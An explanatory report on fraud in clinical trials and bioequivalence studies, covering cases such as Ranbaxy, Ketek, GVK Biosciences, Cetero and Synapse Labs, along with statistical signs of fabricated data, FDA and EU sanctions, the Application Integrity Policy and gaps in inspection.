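Legally, a drug is "adulterated" if it was made in breach of the manufacturing rules, even if nobody can show that a particular pill was contaminated or weak.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) calls the settlement the largest over drug safety with a generic manufacturer at the time. The criminal part was $150 million, including a $130 million fine and $20 million in forfeited money. The civil part was $350 million and settled claims that public health programs had paid for substandard Ranbaxy drugs between April 2003 and September 2010. About $231.8 million of it went to the federal government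 and $118.2 million to the states. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21 percent of the federal share.

Prosecutors and Ranbaxy agreed that the company had gained $100 million from its crimes, so the criminal part of the settlement was one and a half times the gain. Skadden notes that they did not agree on how much the government had paid for the affected drugs, so the civil part can't be compared with the government's loss.

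Ranbaxy could probably afford it. In November 2011 the FDA had allowed it to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, the cholesterol drug, and Eban puts sales in the first six months at $600 million. The FDA allowed this because it judges applications factory by factory, and Ranbaxy would make the drug at an American plant outside the investigation. Ranbaxy had originally applied to make it at one of the Indian plants that the FDA later blacklisted.

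Prosecutors charged no current or former executive. The consent decree named three managers as defendants, but it was a civil order, and two of them took their posts after the alleged conduct.

### The bioequivalence allegations

To get a generic approved, a company normally runs a bioequivalence study, in which volunteers take its own tablet and the brand-name one at different times and the company measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. If the results are close enough, the company doesn't have to repeat the large trials that the brand-name company ran. The bioequivalence study may therefore be the only evidence from people that the generic works like the original.

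In his amended complaint of February 2010, quoted in Pink Sheet (2013), Thakur said he had asked colleagues for the patient records and other raw data behind Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. He said he found little or no data, and that what did exist was fabricated. According to Skadden, he also alleged that senior managers in India and the United States knew and approved.

Eban also reports that company scientists told Thakur's staff they had been ordered to use brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence tests. The study would then have compared the brand with itself, and so would have passed. This kind of fraud could get past the checks an inspector makes at a clinic, because the volunteers would be real and the blood results in the files would match those in the application. To detect it, an inspector would have to find out where the tablets came from or test any that were left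 over.

Kathy Spreen, a physician at Ranbaxy's American office, told Eban that the blood concentration curves for two of the company's drugs exactly matched those for the brand-name versions. Even two batches of the same drug differ slightly, so she asked for the underlying data, which never arrived. Her suspicion was reasonable, but a perfect match could point either to brand-name tablets tested in place of Ranbaxy's or to invented numbers. Eban also found that executives had carried brand-name drugs to India in their luggage, in some cases without declaring them. That is weaker evidence, since generic companies need brand-name drugs for legitimate comparisons, and Eban could not establish what these were for.

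Several people with inside knowledge gave compatible accounts, so the allegations are credible. But none of the seven criminal counts concerns bioequivalence, and neither do the examples in the FDA's 2009 letter. In the State of Connecticut's *State Settlement Agreement*, Ranbaxy expressly denied everything outside its guilty plea. The lack of a bioequivalence charge doesn't clear the company, because prosecutors may leave allegations that are hard to prove out of a plea deal.

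Ranbaxy is therefore only partly a clinical trial case, since the proven falsehoods are in factory records, which come under good manufacturing practice rather than GCP. It is still relevant to trials because the company kept the raw records and the FDA mostly saw reports based on them.

### Why earlier inspections had missed it

The FDA visited Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and again in February 2006, with opposite results. Eban attributes the difference to the second team's inside information. That is probably right, but in the 14 months between the visits, Ranbaxy decided to move its production for the American market from Dewas to Paonta Sahib, so the refrigerators may have been emptier in 2004. Still, Ranbaxy admitted that outside consultants had told it of manufacturing violations at the two factories in 2003 and 2005, so there was probably something to find even then.

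A false stability report gives an inspector little reason for suspicion because it shows passing results from tests at the right intervals. Someone has to compare the report with the laboratory's original records to discover that the dates are wrong, and the 2006 inspectors found that the factory routinely discarded raw data. Ranbaxy replied that it had never thrown any away. The inspectors also had little time. Eban writes that foreign inspections could last less than a week, while domestic ones could take up to six weeks.

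The FDA's reviewers would not have noticed either, because they worked from what the company sent them. "We depend on that information to be truthful," said Gary Buehler, who ran the agency's generic drugs office for ten years.

The consultants knew more than the FDA did. When the agency asked for audits by one of them, Parexel, Ranbaxy claimed the audits were confidential, and in July 2008 prosecutors went to court to get them. The GCP rule against routinely asking for audit reports doesn't cover factory audits like these, and it has an exception for suspected serious breaches. But a regulator won't use that exception unless it suspects a breach, and the FDA apparently didn't suspect one in 2004.

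## How have other fabricated trials come to light?

A former Ranbaxy employee told the FDA where to look. Inspectors have also found fabricated trial data without an informant, and some laboratories drew suspicion because results from different volunteers matched too closely. Often more than one of these contributed. In a study of the antibiotic Ketek, an FDA inspection exposed a doctor who had invented patients, but a monitor had visited her clinic eight months earlier and later testified that the sponsor knew about the problems there.

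### The Ketek safety study

Ketek (telithromycin) is a drug for respiratory infections. The FDA feared that it could harm the liver and wanted more safety data before deciding whether to approve it. The sponsor, Aventis (later Sanofi-Aventis), ran Study 3014, which compared Ketek with an established antibiotic between November 2001 and March 2002. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*, the study enrolled 24,000 patients in five months, with a payment of $400 for each. Aventis hired PPD, a contract research organization (CRO), to monitor the sites.

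Anne Kirkman Campbell enrolled 407 patients, more than any other doctor. At $400 per patient, that came to about $163,000. In February 2002 PPD sent an experienced monitor, Ann Marie Cisneros, to check her site, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*. Cisneros later told Congress that both PPD and Aventis knew of discrepancies in the data and did nothing about them, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'* (2007), which adds that PPD could not be reached for comment.

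Aventis submitted the results in July 2002 without mentioning the problems. An FDA inspector visited Kirkman Campbell from 15 to 24 October. Her site was an obvious choice because she had enrolled so many people. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that a routine check exposed her, and that she had made up some patients and submitted false data for others. In 2004 a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison, fined her $557,251 and ordered her to repay Aventis $925,774.

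She was ordered to repay Aventis as a victim of her fraud, but the FDA later found that "Aventis knew of pervasive problems" at her site, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007). The FDA based this finding on PPD's monitoring records, Aventis's audit records and emails between the two companies. An ordinary inspection would probably not have included the audit records. The FDA also found no evidence that Aventis had promptly corrected or removed investigators who broke the rules.

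The FDA also handled its own findings badly. It asked outside experts to review the study without telling them that its inspectors and criminal investigators were investigating it, according to Scoop's *Lawmakers Demand Answers About Ketek From FDA*. In March 2004 the agency's inspection staff wrote that the study involved "multiple instances of fraud" and that they could not vouch for the data from any site. In 2006 Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Finance Committee, complained that the FDA's website still cited the study in its safety information on Ketek.

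The inspection caught Kirkman Campbell within seven months of the study's end, but some of the people who most needed to know did not find out. Her patients were less than 2 percent of the total, and the FDA could have dropped them from the analysis. The monitoring failure was harder to fix because it left the FDA with little reason to trust the other sites.

### Reused heart tracings at GVK Biosciences

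GVK Biosciences, a CRO, ran bioequivalence studies in Hyderabad, India, for companies that sold generic drugs in Europe. Its staff were supposed to record an electrocardiogram (ECG) for each volunteer. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of 79 UK drugs* reports that French inspectors found signs of falsified ECGs in all nine trials they examined. The trials ran between July 2008 and 2013, and at least ten people took part in the falsification.

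FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap* reports that GVK passed off one person's heart tracing as those of several volunteers. An inspector who compares each volunteer's file with the submitted data could easily miss this, because each file contains a real tracing that matches the reported result. The inspector has to compare the volunteers' tracings with one another to notice that several are suspiciously alike.

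The inspectors found falsified ECGs in all nine trials they examined, which suggests that falsification was normal practice at the site. If only half of GVK's trials had contained falsified ECGs, and the inspectors had picked nine at random, the chance of finding them in all nine would have been 1 in 512.

Whether a generic is equivalent to the original depends on the amount of drug in the blood, which an ECG does not measure. GVK's blood results could have been genuine, but the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee concluded that the faked ECGs cast doubt on all the site's data. This seems reasonable, because staff who will fake an ECG to save a few minutes may well fake something more important.

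### An insider at Cetero Research

Cetero Research was an American contract research organization whose laboratory in Houston measured drug levels in blood samples. FDA inspector Patrick Stone had routinely inspected the laboratory many times over the previous decade, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. The FDA learned of misconduct there only when the company reported it in June 2009.

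Accounts differ on why Cetero came forward. Cetero Research (2011) said publicly that it had discovered a few chemists were recording inaccurate dates and times, and had contacted the FDA on its own initiative. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reports that a whistleblower prompted the company to do so. Both may be true, since the company may have discovered the problem through an employee's complaint.

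Stone returned with two colleagues on 3 May 2010. He recalled that the laboratory's president gave them eight carts of boxed files, admitted that much of the work was fraudulent and said, "You got us." The president declined to comment to ProPublica.

A contract research organization's files named technicians who were not in the building as having done the work 1,900 times over five years, or about once a day, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA cites 'corrupt' CRO for widespread falsification*. Inspectors had found the same kind of false record at Ranbaxy's Batamandi unit.

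CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA’s actions ‘difficult to understand’* reports that Cetero blamed six chemists who had misdated their work to claim weekend pay. If that was all they did, the blood results might still be correct, but the FDA suspected that the laboratory had discarded results it didn't like. The false dates would make it hard to tell whether a chemist had tested a sample once or repeated the test until the result was acceptable.

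In July 2011 the FDA told drug companies that they might have to repeat or confirm Cetero studies from April 2005 to June 2010. Companies had to repeat or completely reanalyze studies from before March 2008, according to RAPS. In its final decision, the agency accepted studies from September 2009 onward without further checks and required an independent audit of those from the previous 18 months, according to CenterWatch's *Cetero reaches final resolution with FDA*.

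### Brook Jackson's complaint about Ventavia

Insiders are sometimes wrong, and even when they may be right, nobody is obliged to determine whether they are. Brook Jackson's complaint concerned Pfizer's late-stage trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. Ventavia Research Group ran three of the trial's sites and hired Jackson in September 2020 as a regional director whose duties included training and quality assurance. Judge Don Willett (2026) recounts what followed in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*.

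In about two weeks at Ventavia, Jackson repeatedly told her supervisors about protocol departures and regulatory violations, and recommended that the company stop enrolling people until it had fixed them. She then told the FDA that the sites were not operating as regulators expected. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit", and resumed enrollment the next day.

In January 2021 Jackson sued Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon, the CRO managing the trial, under the False Claims Act, which Thakur had used against Ranbaxy. She later added the allegation that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data and left out serious adverse events. All three companies asked the court to dismiss the case.

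The court dismissed the suit in March 2023 but then allowed Jackson to revise her complaint. This time the government stepped in to end the suit. It said that her claims lacked merit, relied on "misinformation" and conflicted with public health policy, and that the case would burden the FDA and other agencies. The district court dismissed the fraud claims in August 2024. On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that decision, because claims under this law belong to the government, which may end them over the whistleblower's objection.

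The ruling does not settle whether Jackson was right about the data, because the appeals court did not need to examine the trial's scientific merits. No court has found that Ventavia or Pfizer fabricated anything. The government's opinion that the claims lacked merit is some evidence against them, but the government was also defending its own decisions to authorize and buy the vaccine. Protocol violations can make a site unreliable without anyone inventing data, so Jackson's early complaints could be correct even if the later allegation of fraud is not.

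She also lost her claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her. The appeals court found the timing of her dismissal "suspicious", according to Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026), a law firm's analysis. But the False Claims Act protects people who try to expose fraud against the government, and her complaint did not adequately show that she had been doing so or that Ventavia knew it. This may discourage other insiders, because a quality manager at a clinic is much more likely to notice unsigned consent forms than to know what the sponsor has told the government.

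The appeals court is due to issue its formal mandate on 4 January 2027, and Jackson could in theory still ask for a rehearing before then, according to PresseCop24's *New Orleans*, a German news report. She can't bring the same federal fraud claims again, though the government could.

### Volunteers with the same blood levels

In a bioequivalence study, the drug levels in each volunteer's blood samples form a curve that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body clears it. People absorb and clear drugs at different speeds, so their curves should differ.

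A dishonest laboratory can improve the results simply by swapping blood samples or copying numbers. Suppose one volunteer absorbs much less of the generic than of the original, while another absorbs both equally well. Replacing the first volunteer's results with the second's makes the two drugs look more alike, but it also gives two people the same curves.

At Semler Research Centre, a CRO in Bangalore, FDA inspectors found that someone had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. The World Health Organization also found manipulation in its own inspections, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Semler*. The agency says these inspections, not a statistical test, prompted its review in 2016. Substituted samples can still leave matching curves in the data, which someone could find later without visiting the laboratory.

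Spanish inspectors found such a pattern at Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, in remote inspections in 2020 and 2022. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024) describes several pairs of volunteers with overlapping curves in each of more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018. The inspectors also found that Synapse could not show its computer systems protected the data. Synapse accepted most of the findings and could not rule out that someone had deliberately misrepresented data.

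Drug companies that had used Synapse pointed out that EU, British and American regulators had previously inspected it and found it compliant. The European committee replied that an inspection can miss serious violations. The companies' argument arguably supported the committee's position more than their own, since several teams had visited the site without noticing what the Spanish inspectors found remotely. The FDA has good reasons not to treat remote assessments as a substitute for visits, but a visit may add little when the evidence is in the trial data.

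The companies also suggested that volunteers of the same race, some of them related, might process a drug at similar rates. The committee answered that this could not give two people exactly the same blood levels over time. An invented example shows why, using drug concentrations in nanograms per milliliter.

| Hours after dose | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Volunteer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1 | 42.5 | 25.4 |
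| 2 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 61.0 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 58.7 |
| 12 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 33.1 |

Volunteer 3 differs from volunteer 1 by at least 31 percent at every time point. Volunteers 1 and 2 never differ by more than 1 percent, which is too close even for two measurements of the same blood. If the laboratory's measurements had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percent, testing the same five samples twice would typically give results that differed by 5 or 6 percent. The chance that all five pairs would agree within 1 percent is about 1 in 56,000. Copied numbers can explain such close agreement, but the volunteers being relatives with similar metabolisms can't.

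Real curves are rarely so clear-cut, and some will match by chance. If 30 volunteers each take both drugs, there are 60 curves and 1,740 pairs of curves from different people. If genuine curves look like copies once in 10,000 pairs, and the pairs are independent, about 16 percent of genuine studies would contain at least one match, but only about 1 in 1,300 would contain three or more. A single match is therefore a reason to check the original instrument files, while several matches in each of 20 studies would be very hard to explain by chance.

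The companies ran their own software on the Synapse studies and found overlapping curves in only two. The committee was not persuaded, saying that a check of unreliable data could not remove its doubts. A clean result is some evidence against simple copying, but its strength depends on how often the software misses copied curves, and a careful forger could alter each copied number by a few percent to avoid detection. The committee's position is defensible, but it meant that a company with an honest study could not clear it by reanalyzing the data and needed other evidence.

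Austrian and German inspectors found the same kind of pattern at another laboratory, Panexcell in Mumbai, where samples from different people were "exceptionally similar", according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*.

### Sites with too little variation

Central monitors can look for similar signs in ordinary trials. A person who makes up blood pressures tends to choose plausible, middling values and leave out the occasional extreme one, so the numbers vary too little.

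Suppose a trial has 50 sites with 20 patients each. Across the trial, the fall in blood pressure has a standard deviation of 12 points, but at one site it is only 5. If the readings follow a bell curve and the site is honest, the chance of so little variation is about 1 in 43,000. Fewer than 1 in 800 honest trials of this size would have such a site. A standard deviation of 7 would be much weaker evidence of fabrication. The chance of a value that low at any one honest site is about 1 in 290, but about 16 percent of honest trials with 50 sites would have at least one.

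The last digits of blood pressure readings can also reveal made-up data. With an automatic cuff, each final digit should appear in about a tenth of readings. In 200 readings, about 20 should end in 7, and 38 would be more than four standard deviations too many. But nurses reading a manual gauge often round to the nearest ten, so monitors should compare sites that use the same equipment. Low variation can also have an innocent explanation, such as a clinic recruiting very similar patients.

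Because most sites are honest, even a good test mostly flags honest ones. In the earlier example, two of 100 sites fabricate data. If a test catches 80 percent of fabricating sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones, it will flag an average of 1.6 fabricating sites and 4.9 honest ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged sites will be fabricating data. That isn't enough evidence to accuse a site, but an inspector who picks a flagged site is about 12 times as likely to choose one that fabricates data as an inspector who picks at random.

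These error rates are invented, and real ones will depend on how the fraud is done. For example, an investigator who copies real readings from patients outside the trial could pass tests of both variance and digits. Real error rates are also hard to measure, since a study of known frauds leaves out undetected ones.

### The medicines affected

One dishonest laboratory can undermine far more medicines than one dishonest clinic, because many companies may use the same laboratory. The figures for GVK come from the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences*. The figures for the other European cases come from FDAnews' *EMA Suspends 136 Drugs Due to Flawed Bioequivalence Studies*, the trade report *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* and Citeline's *EMA Recommends Dozens Of Suspensions Over Flawed Synchron Studies*, which covers another Indian contract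 research organization. The Cetero figure comes from ProPublica's *Six Drugs the FDA Doesn't Want You to Know*.

| Laboratory | Medicines affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences | Over 1,000 forms and strengths | EU committee recommended suspending about 700 in 2015 |
| Semler | Not stated as a total | EU committee recommended suspending 136 in 2016 |
| Synchron | Not stated as a total | EU committee recommended suspending about 100 |
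| Synapse Labs | Over 400 products | EU committee recommended suspending most of them, and confirmed this in 2024 |
| Cetero Research | About 100 drugs | FDA had withdrawn none when Scientific American reported on the case |

The GVK figure looks larger partly because the agency counted each strength of a drug separately, so newspaper reports of "700 drugs" overstate the number of different medicines. EU countries could also keep a medicine on sale if patients had no good alternative. In the Synapse case, they could postpone a suspension for up to two years while the company produced new data within one year, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Synapse*.

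The FDA did not publish the names of the drugs tested at Cetero, saying that this would reveal confidential commercial information, so patients and doctors could not tell which of their medicines depended on the suspect tests. ProPublica identified six of the drugs.

The European agency found no evidence that the medicines tested at GVK, Semler or Synapse had harmed anyone or failed to work. This is only somewhat reassuring because, as the agency's own committee noted in the Synapse case, safety reporting may not be designed to detect a generic that isn't equivalent to the original. If a blood-pressure tablet delivers 30 percent less of the drug than it should, a doctor will probably raise the dose or try another tablet, and may not think to report it.

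## What can regulators do to a sponsor whose data fail?

A regulator can disregard the data, keep the drug off the market, ban the people responsible from further trials or pass the case to prosecutors. FDA staff can take the milder steps themselves with fairly little proof. Large fines and prison sentences generally require a court and evidence that somebody knew the data were false.

### The sanctions, from mild to severe

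The order in the table is approximate, because losing approval for a best-selling drug can cost a company more than a fine.

| Sanction | Who decides | Against whom | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding a site's data and repeating the analysis | FDA reviewers | Nobody directly | Doubt about the data, even without a violation |
| Warning letter | The FDA | Investigator, sponsor or CRO | Inspection evidence of significant violations |
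| Refusal or withdrawal of approval | The FDA, which must offer a hearing before a withdrawal | The drug's maker | An untrue statement of an important fact, or too little reliable evidence |
| EU suspension of marketing | The European Commission or national authorities, after the European Medicines Agency's committee gives its opinion | The drug's maker | Incorrect supporting data, or no reliable evidence that benefits outweigh risks |
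| Disqualification | The FDA's commissioner, after the investigator has had a chance to respond | Clinical investigator | Repeated or deliberate violations or false reports |
| Application Integrity Policy | The director of the FDA center responsible for the product | Anyone who submits applications | Usually a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that puts the data in doubt |
| Debarment | The FDA | A person or a company | Usually a criminal conviction |
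| False Claims Act suit | A federal court, unless the parties settle | Anyone who knowingly causes the government to pay a false claim | More likely than not |
| Prosecution for false statements | A criminal court, after the Justice Department brings charges | A person or a company | Beyond reasonable doubt, including that the falsehood was deliberate |

Excluding a site's data can cause an application to fail, even though it isn't a punishment. Suppose that in Anna's trial the tablet lowered blood pressure by 3 points more than the placebo overall, but by 18 points more at Dr Brandt's clinic. Without the clinic's 40 patients, the difference is 1.9 points. If individual results have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.9, so the trial no longer clearly shows that the tablet works. If the overall difference had been 6 points, it would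 still be 5.1 without the clinic, and the FDA could approve the tablet.

The FDA can exclude data even when nobody broke a rule. GAO gives the example of a vaguely worded protocol that an investigator applies inconsistently. Even if she complied with it, reviewers can decide that her data are unreliable. If the drug still looks safe and effective without those data, the agency may discuss with the company how the label should describe the smaller trial. Reviewers recommended a step such as excluding data or requesting more information for 21 percent of brand-name applications with inspections between fiscal 2015 and 2019, according to a preliminary FDA analysis.

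In a warning letter, the FDA asks for corrections but does not impose a fine. It publishes the letter, so sponsors can read it when choosing investigators for their next trial.

Refusing approval is much more serious. Under FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), the agency ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval when fraud has made an application's data unreliable, even if the company offers genuine data to replace them. The company has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and its most senior responsible official should certify that the new one is true. This rule is sensible because a company that could swap in real data after getting caught would lose little by trying false data first.

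The FDA also has a less drastic option for generics, which pharmacists can often substitute for the brand-name drug without asking the doctor. When the FDA rejects the bioequivalence study behind a generic, it can leave the drug approved but change its rating so that it no longer counts as substitutable. The FDA did this to drugs tested at Raptim Research, an Indian contract laboratory. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reports that between 100 and 200 generic applications lost their rating after the FDA rejected all data from Synchron and another contract research organization. The companies that had hired the laboratories then had to decide whether to repeat the studies.

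### Penalties for people and companies

If Dr Brandt had falsified her readings, the FDA could disqualify her from running further trials of products it regulates. It would have to show that she repeatedly or deliberately broke the rules or submitted false information. If it could show that she did so repeatedly, it wouldn't need to prove intent. She could explain herself in writing or at a meeting, and then ask for a formal hearing. If the FDA disqualified her, it would also check whether the applications that used her data had enough support without them.

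Debarment goes further, because a debarred person can't work in any capacity for a company that has a drug application pending or approved. Under a 1992 law, the FDA must permanently debar anyone convicted of a federal felony related to a drug's development or approval, and it can debar others for a limited time. It must debar a company only if the company's felony concerned a generic drug application, and that debarment covers only generic drug applications.

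To win a False Claims Act suit, the government or the whistleblower has to show that false data led to a claim for public money and that the defendant knew the data were false or recklessly ignored it. The court can award three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Many companies settle first, as Ranbaxy did. Prosecutors who charge someone with making false statements don't need to show any loss, but they must prove that the person lied deliberately about something important to a federal agency's decision. The maximum sentence is normally five years for each false statement.

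Because of these differences in proof, destroying records protects individuals at a dishonest company from prison better than it protects the company's drug application. Without the original charts, prosecutors may be unable to show who changed a reading or why. But the company has to convince the FDA that its drug works, so missing records count against it when it asks for approval.

### How the Application Integrity Policy works

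In 2009, the FDA stopped reviewing some of Ranbaxy's applications under its Application Integrity Policy, which it had adopted in 1991 in response to a scandal over generic drugs. Investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities from generic companies and that eleven companies had submitted falsified data. The FDA's instructions to staff, *Application Integrity Policy*, set out the procedure.

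Suppose FDA inspectors find that the sponsor of Anna's trial told the CRO's data manager to lower 60 of the tablet group's readings. FDA field staff first investigate how far the problem extends, including whether the same people handled data for the sponsor's other drugs. Meanwhile, reviewers shouldn't discuss their suspicions with the sponsor unless the center's compliance office tells them to, presumably so the sponsor can't prepare a cover story.

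The center then decides whether there is a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the data. A pattern means more than one instance, but a single act can be a practice. Wrongful acts include repeated errors caused by incompetence or negligence, not only dishonesty. If only one application is in doubt, the FDA normally refuses or withdraws approval. It applies the policy to a single application only when the cause is company-wide, such as untrained staff or missing procedures.

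If the sponsor's other drugs are affected, the center's director sends the sponsor a letter listing the applications covered. The sponsor has ten days to say what it will do about each one. FDA reviewers stop their scientific review, though they may first reach a convenient stopping point. A new drug expected to sell $500 million a year loses about $1.4 million in sales for each day of delay.

The FDA can make exceptions to the policy for drugs that patients badly need or that other companies can't supply in sufficient quantity. It also continues to review side-effect reports and label changes that protect patients. Without these exceptions, patients would suffer for the sponsor's misconduct.

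To get the 1991 policy lifted, the sponsor must look for every other wrongful act in its applications, with help from a qualified, independent outside consultant. The FDA checks the audit plan, and the sponsor must give the FDA the consultant's reports as soon as it receives them. Under normal GCP practice, by contrast, regulators don't ask for audit reports. The sponsor still picks and pays the consultant, but it has less opportunity to soften the findings before the FDA reads them.

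The sponsor also writes and carries out a corrective plan. It has to take authority over FDA-regulated matters away from anyone who may have been involved, put a senior manager in charge of the plan, and retest or recall suspect products where appropriate. It withdraws the questionable applications as well.

Finally, FDA field staff inspect the company and confirm in writing that it has done all this. The center's director can then lift the policy, but only for all the affected applications at once, so a company can't fix the problems behind its most profitable drug and ignore the rest.

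Firms can spend a long time on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*. Diagnostic Products Corporation was on it for about 18 months from March 2004, and Hill Dermaceuticals for just over ten years from October 2011. The list, last revised in December 2021, has eleven firms, including Ranbaxy for its Paonta Sahib site. As far as the FDA knows, five of the eleven have gone out of business.

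The revision history shows no firm added after Hill in 2011. This may be because companies have become more honest or because the FDA prefers to reject studies one at a time. The instructions don't bind the agency, so it can decline to apply the policy even to a company that meets the test.

### Zolgensma

The FDA has the most power over a company before it approves the company's drug, as the case of Novartis's gene therapy Zolgensma shows. Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, a leading genetic cause of infant death. Novartis bought the therapy's developer, AveXis, for $8.7 billion in April 2018 (Mezher, 2019, *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma*). The FDA approved Zolgensma for children under two on 24 May 2019. Five weeks later, on 28 June, AveXis told the agency that the application contained manipulated data.

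The data came from tests in mice, so GCP did not apply. The tests compared older and newer versions of the therapy, and the company had used the results to support its manufacturing process. AveXis (2019) told patients' families that it had stopped using the test in June 2018.

According to The BMJ, AveXis learned of the manipulation in March 2019, at least 54 days before the approval. The journal adds that if the FDA had known, it would have delayed its approval decision so that it could investigate.

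SMA News Today's *AveXis Knew of ‘Manipulated’ Data in Zolgensma Application* quotes the company's explanation that it told the FDA once it had interim conclusions from its own investigation. Novartis (2019) described this as voluntary disclosure. AveXis did come forward, and a company can reasonably check an allegation before reporting it. But a company awaiting approval has a strong incentive to investigate slowly, and AveXis could have told the FDA in March that it was looking into a problem.

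The FDA inspected AveXis's laboratory in San Diego in July. BioPharm International's *Data Integrity Violations Draw Strong FDA Rebukes* reports that inspectors found incomplete records and that managers had not thoroughly reviewed unexplained discrepancies in potency tests. Novartis dismissed the scientists linked to the data manipulation.

In August, the FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* made the case public and raised the possibility of civil or criminal penalties. The agency left Zolgensma on the market because the manipulation affected only a small part of the product testing data and did not change its view of the human trials. Neither AveXis nor Novartis is on the Application Integrity Policy list, which is consistent with the FDA's normal practice of not using the policy when only one application is in doubt.

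Keeping the therapy available was probably right, since withdrawing it would have hurt infants. Delaying the approval might have hurt some of them too, but that was the FDA's decision, and AveXis's silence prevented the agency from making it. Once the therapy was on sale, the FDA could no longer delay approval, so only a separate penalty could make the company regret waiting to report the manipulation. The FDA has considered requiring sponsors of clinical studies to report suspected falsification promptly. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Regulatory Pipeline Includes DTC, Inspection Requirement Updates* reports that the plan returned to the government's agenda after being inactive.

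### Why the FDA softens its inspectors' recommendations

FDA inspections rarely lead to regulatory action. GAO found that FDA classified 3 percent of its clinical research inspections for drugs as "official action indicated" (OAI) between fiscal 2012 and 2020. The annual share was 3 to 7 percent until 2017 and 1 to 2 percent afterwards. FDA officials could not give a specific reason for the decline, but suggested that trials might have improved and that a 2017 reorganization had given the program more specialized inspectors.

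Inspectors recommended OAI more often than the drug center assigned it. The center chose a milder class in nearly 60 percent of the cases where inspectors had recommended OAI, and it raised fewer than 1 percent of milder recommendations to OAI. Together these figures imply that inspectors recommended OAI for roughly 6 percent of inspections. The center's decisions therefore cut the number of OAI classifications by about half, but most sites would not have received one even if the center had followed every recommendation.

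GAO interviewed 15 of the roughly 100 inspectors, too few to represent them all. Six felt that the FDA was not holding some sites accountable for worrying problems. Ten described collecting extra evidence or holding repeated discussions to support an OAI recommendation. Four complained that when they recommended OAI, they had five days to write the report, including a supervisor's review, instead of the usual 30. If that pressure leads some inspectors to recommend a milder class from the start, the 60 percent figure does not include those cases.

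FDA officials gave several reasons for overruling inspectors. A site may later find documents that answer the inspector's concerns, such as the worksheet missing from Dr Brandt's clinic. The wording of the protocol also matters. Skipping a repeat blood pressure reading is a violation if the protocol says a nurse "must" take it, but not if it says she "may". The center also considers how serious a violation is and whether it affected participants or the data.

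These are good reasons to change a classification, but GAO doesn't report how many changes each one explains. The officials' other argument is weaker. They said the center's main job is to decide whether the data are reliable, which it can do whatever class it assigns. By then the trial is usually over, and many investigators never run another, so regulatory action would correct little.

That may be true of the investigator in question, but sanctions are also supposed to deter people whom the FDA never inspects. If 1 percent of sites get an inspection and 3 percent of those inspections end in an OAI, only about 3 sites in 10,000 receive one. A site that invents patients should be more likely than that to receive one, but probably not likely enough to deter a dishonest investigator.

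### The gap in the bioequivalence rules

The FDA has even less power over most bioequivalence studies for generic drugs. Its rules require whoever runs such a study to keep samples of the drug, obtain consent and ethics approval, and report serious side effects. According to GAO, the rules do not specifically require anyone to follow the protocol or keep the study's records. Most studies for brand-name drugs come under the broader trial regulations, which require both.

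An inspector who finds that a laboratory has thrown away its worksheets may therefore have no violation to cite. Six of the inspectors GAO interviewed described this difficulty. GAO calculated that up to 70 percent of FDA inspections of organizations that run bioequivalence and similar studies involve generics covered by the weaker rules. This may help explain why only one of the 137 inspections of these organizations in fiscal 2024 ended in an OAI.

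The FDA can still reject the study, but it usually can't disqualify the laboratory from future work. The public may not hear of the problem either, since the agency's online inspection database generally leaves out observations that aren't violations. Another drug company could hire the same laboratory without knowing what inspectors had seen there. This gap is strange because the approval of generic drugs depends so heavily on these studies.

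The FDA has planned to change the rules since 2020. The proposal would set basic requirements for how laboratories conduct these studies, so that the FDA can verify their data. Oakes (2021), in *HHS proposes updates to patient labeling, BA/BE study regulation*, found the change on the department's list of planned rules in March 2021. By the time of GAO's report in February 2024, the FDA had postponed the first draft five times and was aiming for April 2024. It missed that date too, and HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published in September 2025, still listed the rule as a future proposal, due in January 2026.

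The FDA appears not to have published the proposal since then, so the gap probably remains. After publication, the agency must still take public comments and write a final rule. Officials told GAO that the whole process usually takes three to five years, but can take ten.

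## Does inspection make trial evidence more reliable?

Inspection could make trial evidence more reliable by deterring fraud, reducing ordinary errors, or leading people to correct conclusions that rest on bad data. The evidence is strongest for corrected conclusions, at least inside the FDA, where reviewers sometimes exclude data after an inspection. Nobody appears to have tested deterrence directly. A direct test would require a regulator to promise some randomly chosen sites that no inspector would come, then find out how many of them cheated.

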